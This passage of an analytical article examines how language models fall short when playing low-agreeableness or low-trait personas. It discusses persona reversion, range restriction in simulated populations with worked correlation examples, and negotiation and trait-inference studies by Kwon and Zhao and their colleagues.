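| Start of the conversation | 4.90 | 2.00 | 0.90 |
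| After going halfway back | 4.65 | 3.20 | 1.85 |
| After returning completely | 4.40 | 4.40 | 2.80 |

The cruel persona moves 1.2 points and the kind one 0.25, and the asymmetry doubles, although neither persona was more fragile than the other. A study of reversion should therefore report what fraction of the distance each persona has returned, as well as the number of points. It should also give the questionnaire to copies of the conversation taken at several stages, because inserting it into the original could prompt the model to resume its role.

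### Simulated people with a missing end

Researchers use personas to simulate survey respondents, negotiators and other groups. If the models can't play the most disagreeable members of a population, the simulated group will be more agreeable on average and less varied than the real one. This loss of variety, called range restriction, weakens correlations between agreeableness and anything it affects.

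Suppose a simulation has equal numbers of people at five levels of agreeableness, but the model gets only halfway from the middle of the scale to each low level.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.0 | 2.00 |
| Level reached | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.3 | 1.16 |

Suppose also that each point of agreeableness adds $1 to what a person gives to charity, and that everything else affecting the gift has a variance of 6. If *V* is the variance of agreeableness, its correlation with the gift is

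*r* = √(*V*/(*V* + 6))

This gives 0.50 for the intended population and 0.40 for the simulated one. Agreeableness has the same effect on each person in both populations, but the researcher would need about two-thirds more people to detect it in the simulated one.

The calculation assumes that behaviour follows the level the model reached on the questionnaire. A model that won't agree with the item "Insult people" might still bargain as ruthlessly as intended, and then the correlation with the prompted level would not weaken. Strongly worded personas can also inflate correlations by spreading scores too widely. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, Gemma 2 9B's agreeableness scores were almost twice as spread out as people's, which would make a true correlation of 0.30 appear as about 0.50.

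In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues compared 248 human dialogues about a disputed online purchase with simulations of the same dispute by GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave the simulated people personalities drawn from the human distribution. More neurotic people were less likely to accept an offer, but no model reproduced this. In all three models, more agreeable agents got worse deals, while no trait predicted people's results.

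Range restriction could explain the missing effect of neuroticism if the anxious personas came out too calm, but it can't explain why agreeableness mattered more in the models than in people. The study's design may have contributed, since it gave an apology more weight in the preferences of more agreeable agents. A model told it is "very cooperative" may also apply that description to every decision, whereas a person's agreeableness competes with many other motives.

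Some of the models' habits persisted under every persona. Kwon and colleagues counted how often each side responded in kind to a threat or an appeal to rights. People did so 35% of the time, Claude 13% and GPT-4o mini 49%, and these rates varied little between personality traits. All three models relied on proposals more than people did and tended to make concessions earlier. This tendency to concede was present almost from the start, so it doesn't show that a disagreeable persona was wearing off.

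A simulation that first has to infer personalities from data can miss low trait levels before the model plays anyone. Zhao and colleagues asked Gemma 3 4B to infer a user's trait level from stated preferences, such as enjoying concerts only from the standing area near the stage. It was right every time the correct level was high, but only 0% to 40% of the time, depending on the trait, when the correct level was low. Overall it got 54.5% of 200 cases right, so if half the cases were low, it recognised only about nine of those 100.

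Suppose half of a real population is low on a trait, and the model correctly labels 9% of that half and all of the other half. It would label 95.5% of the population as high, and the correlation between the true and inferred levels would be only 0.22.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to social desirability bias from training on human feedback, but their neuroticism results don't fit that explanation. The model recognised high neuroticism every time and low neuroticism, the desirable end, only 40% of the time. A general tendency to answer "high" fits these results better. Neuroticism is also an imperfect test of social desirability bias here, because the researchers defined a highly neurotic preference as one for safety and comfort, such as a longer layover between flights, which few people would be embarrassed to admit.

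The problem also seems to depend on how capable the model is. In a related task, models had to choose the answer that suited a user, given only trait labels for the user's preferences and for each possible answer. For users with low trait levels, Gemma 3 4B chose correctly between 0% and 20% of the time, GPT-4o mini at least 85%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro at least 97.5%.
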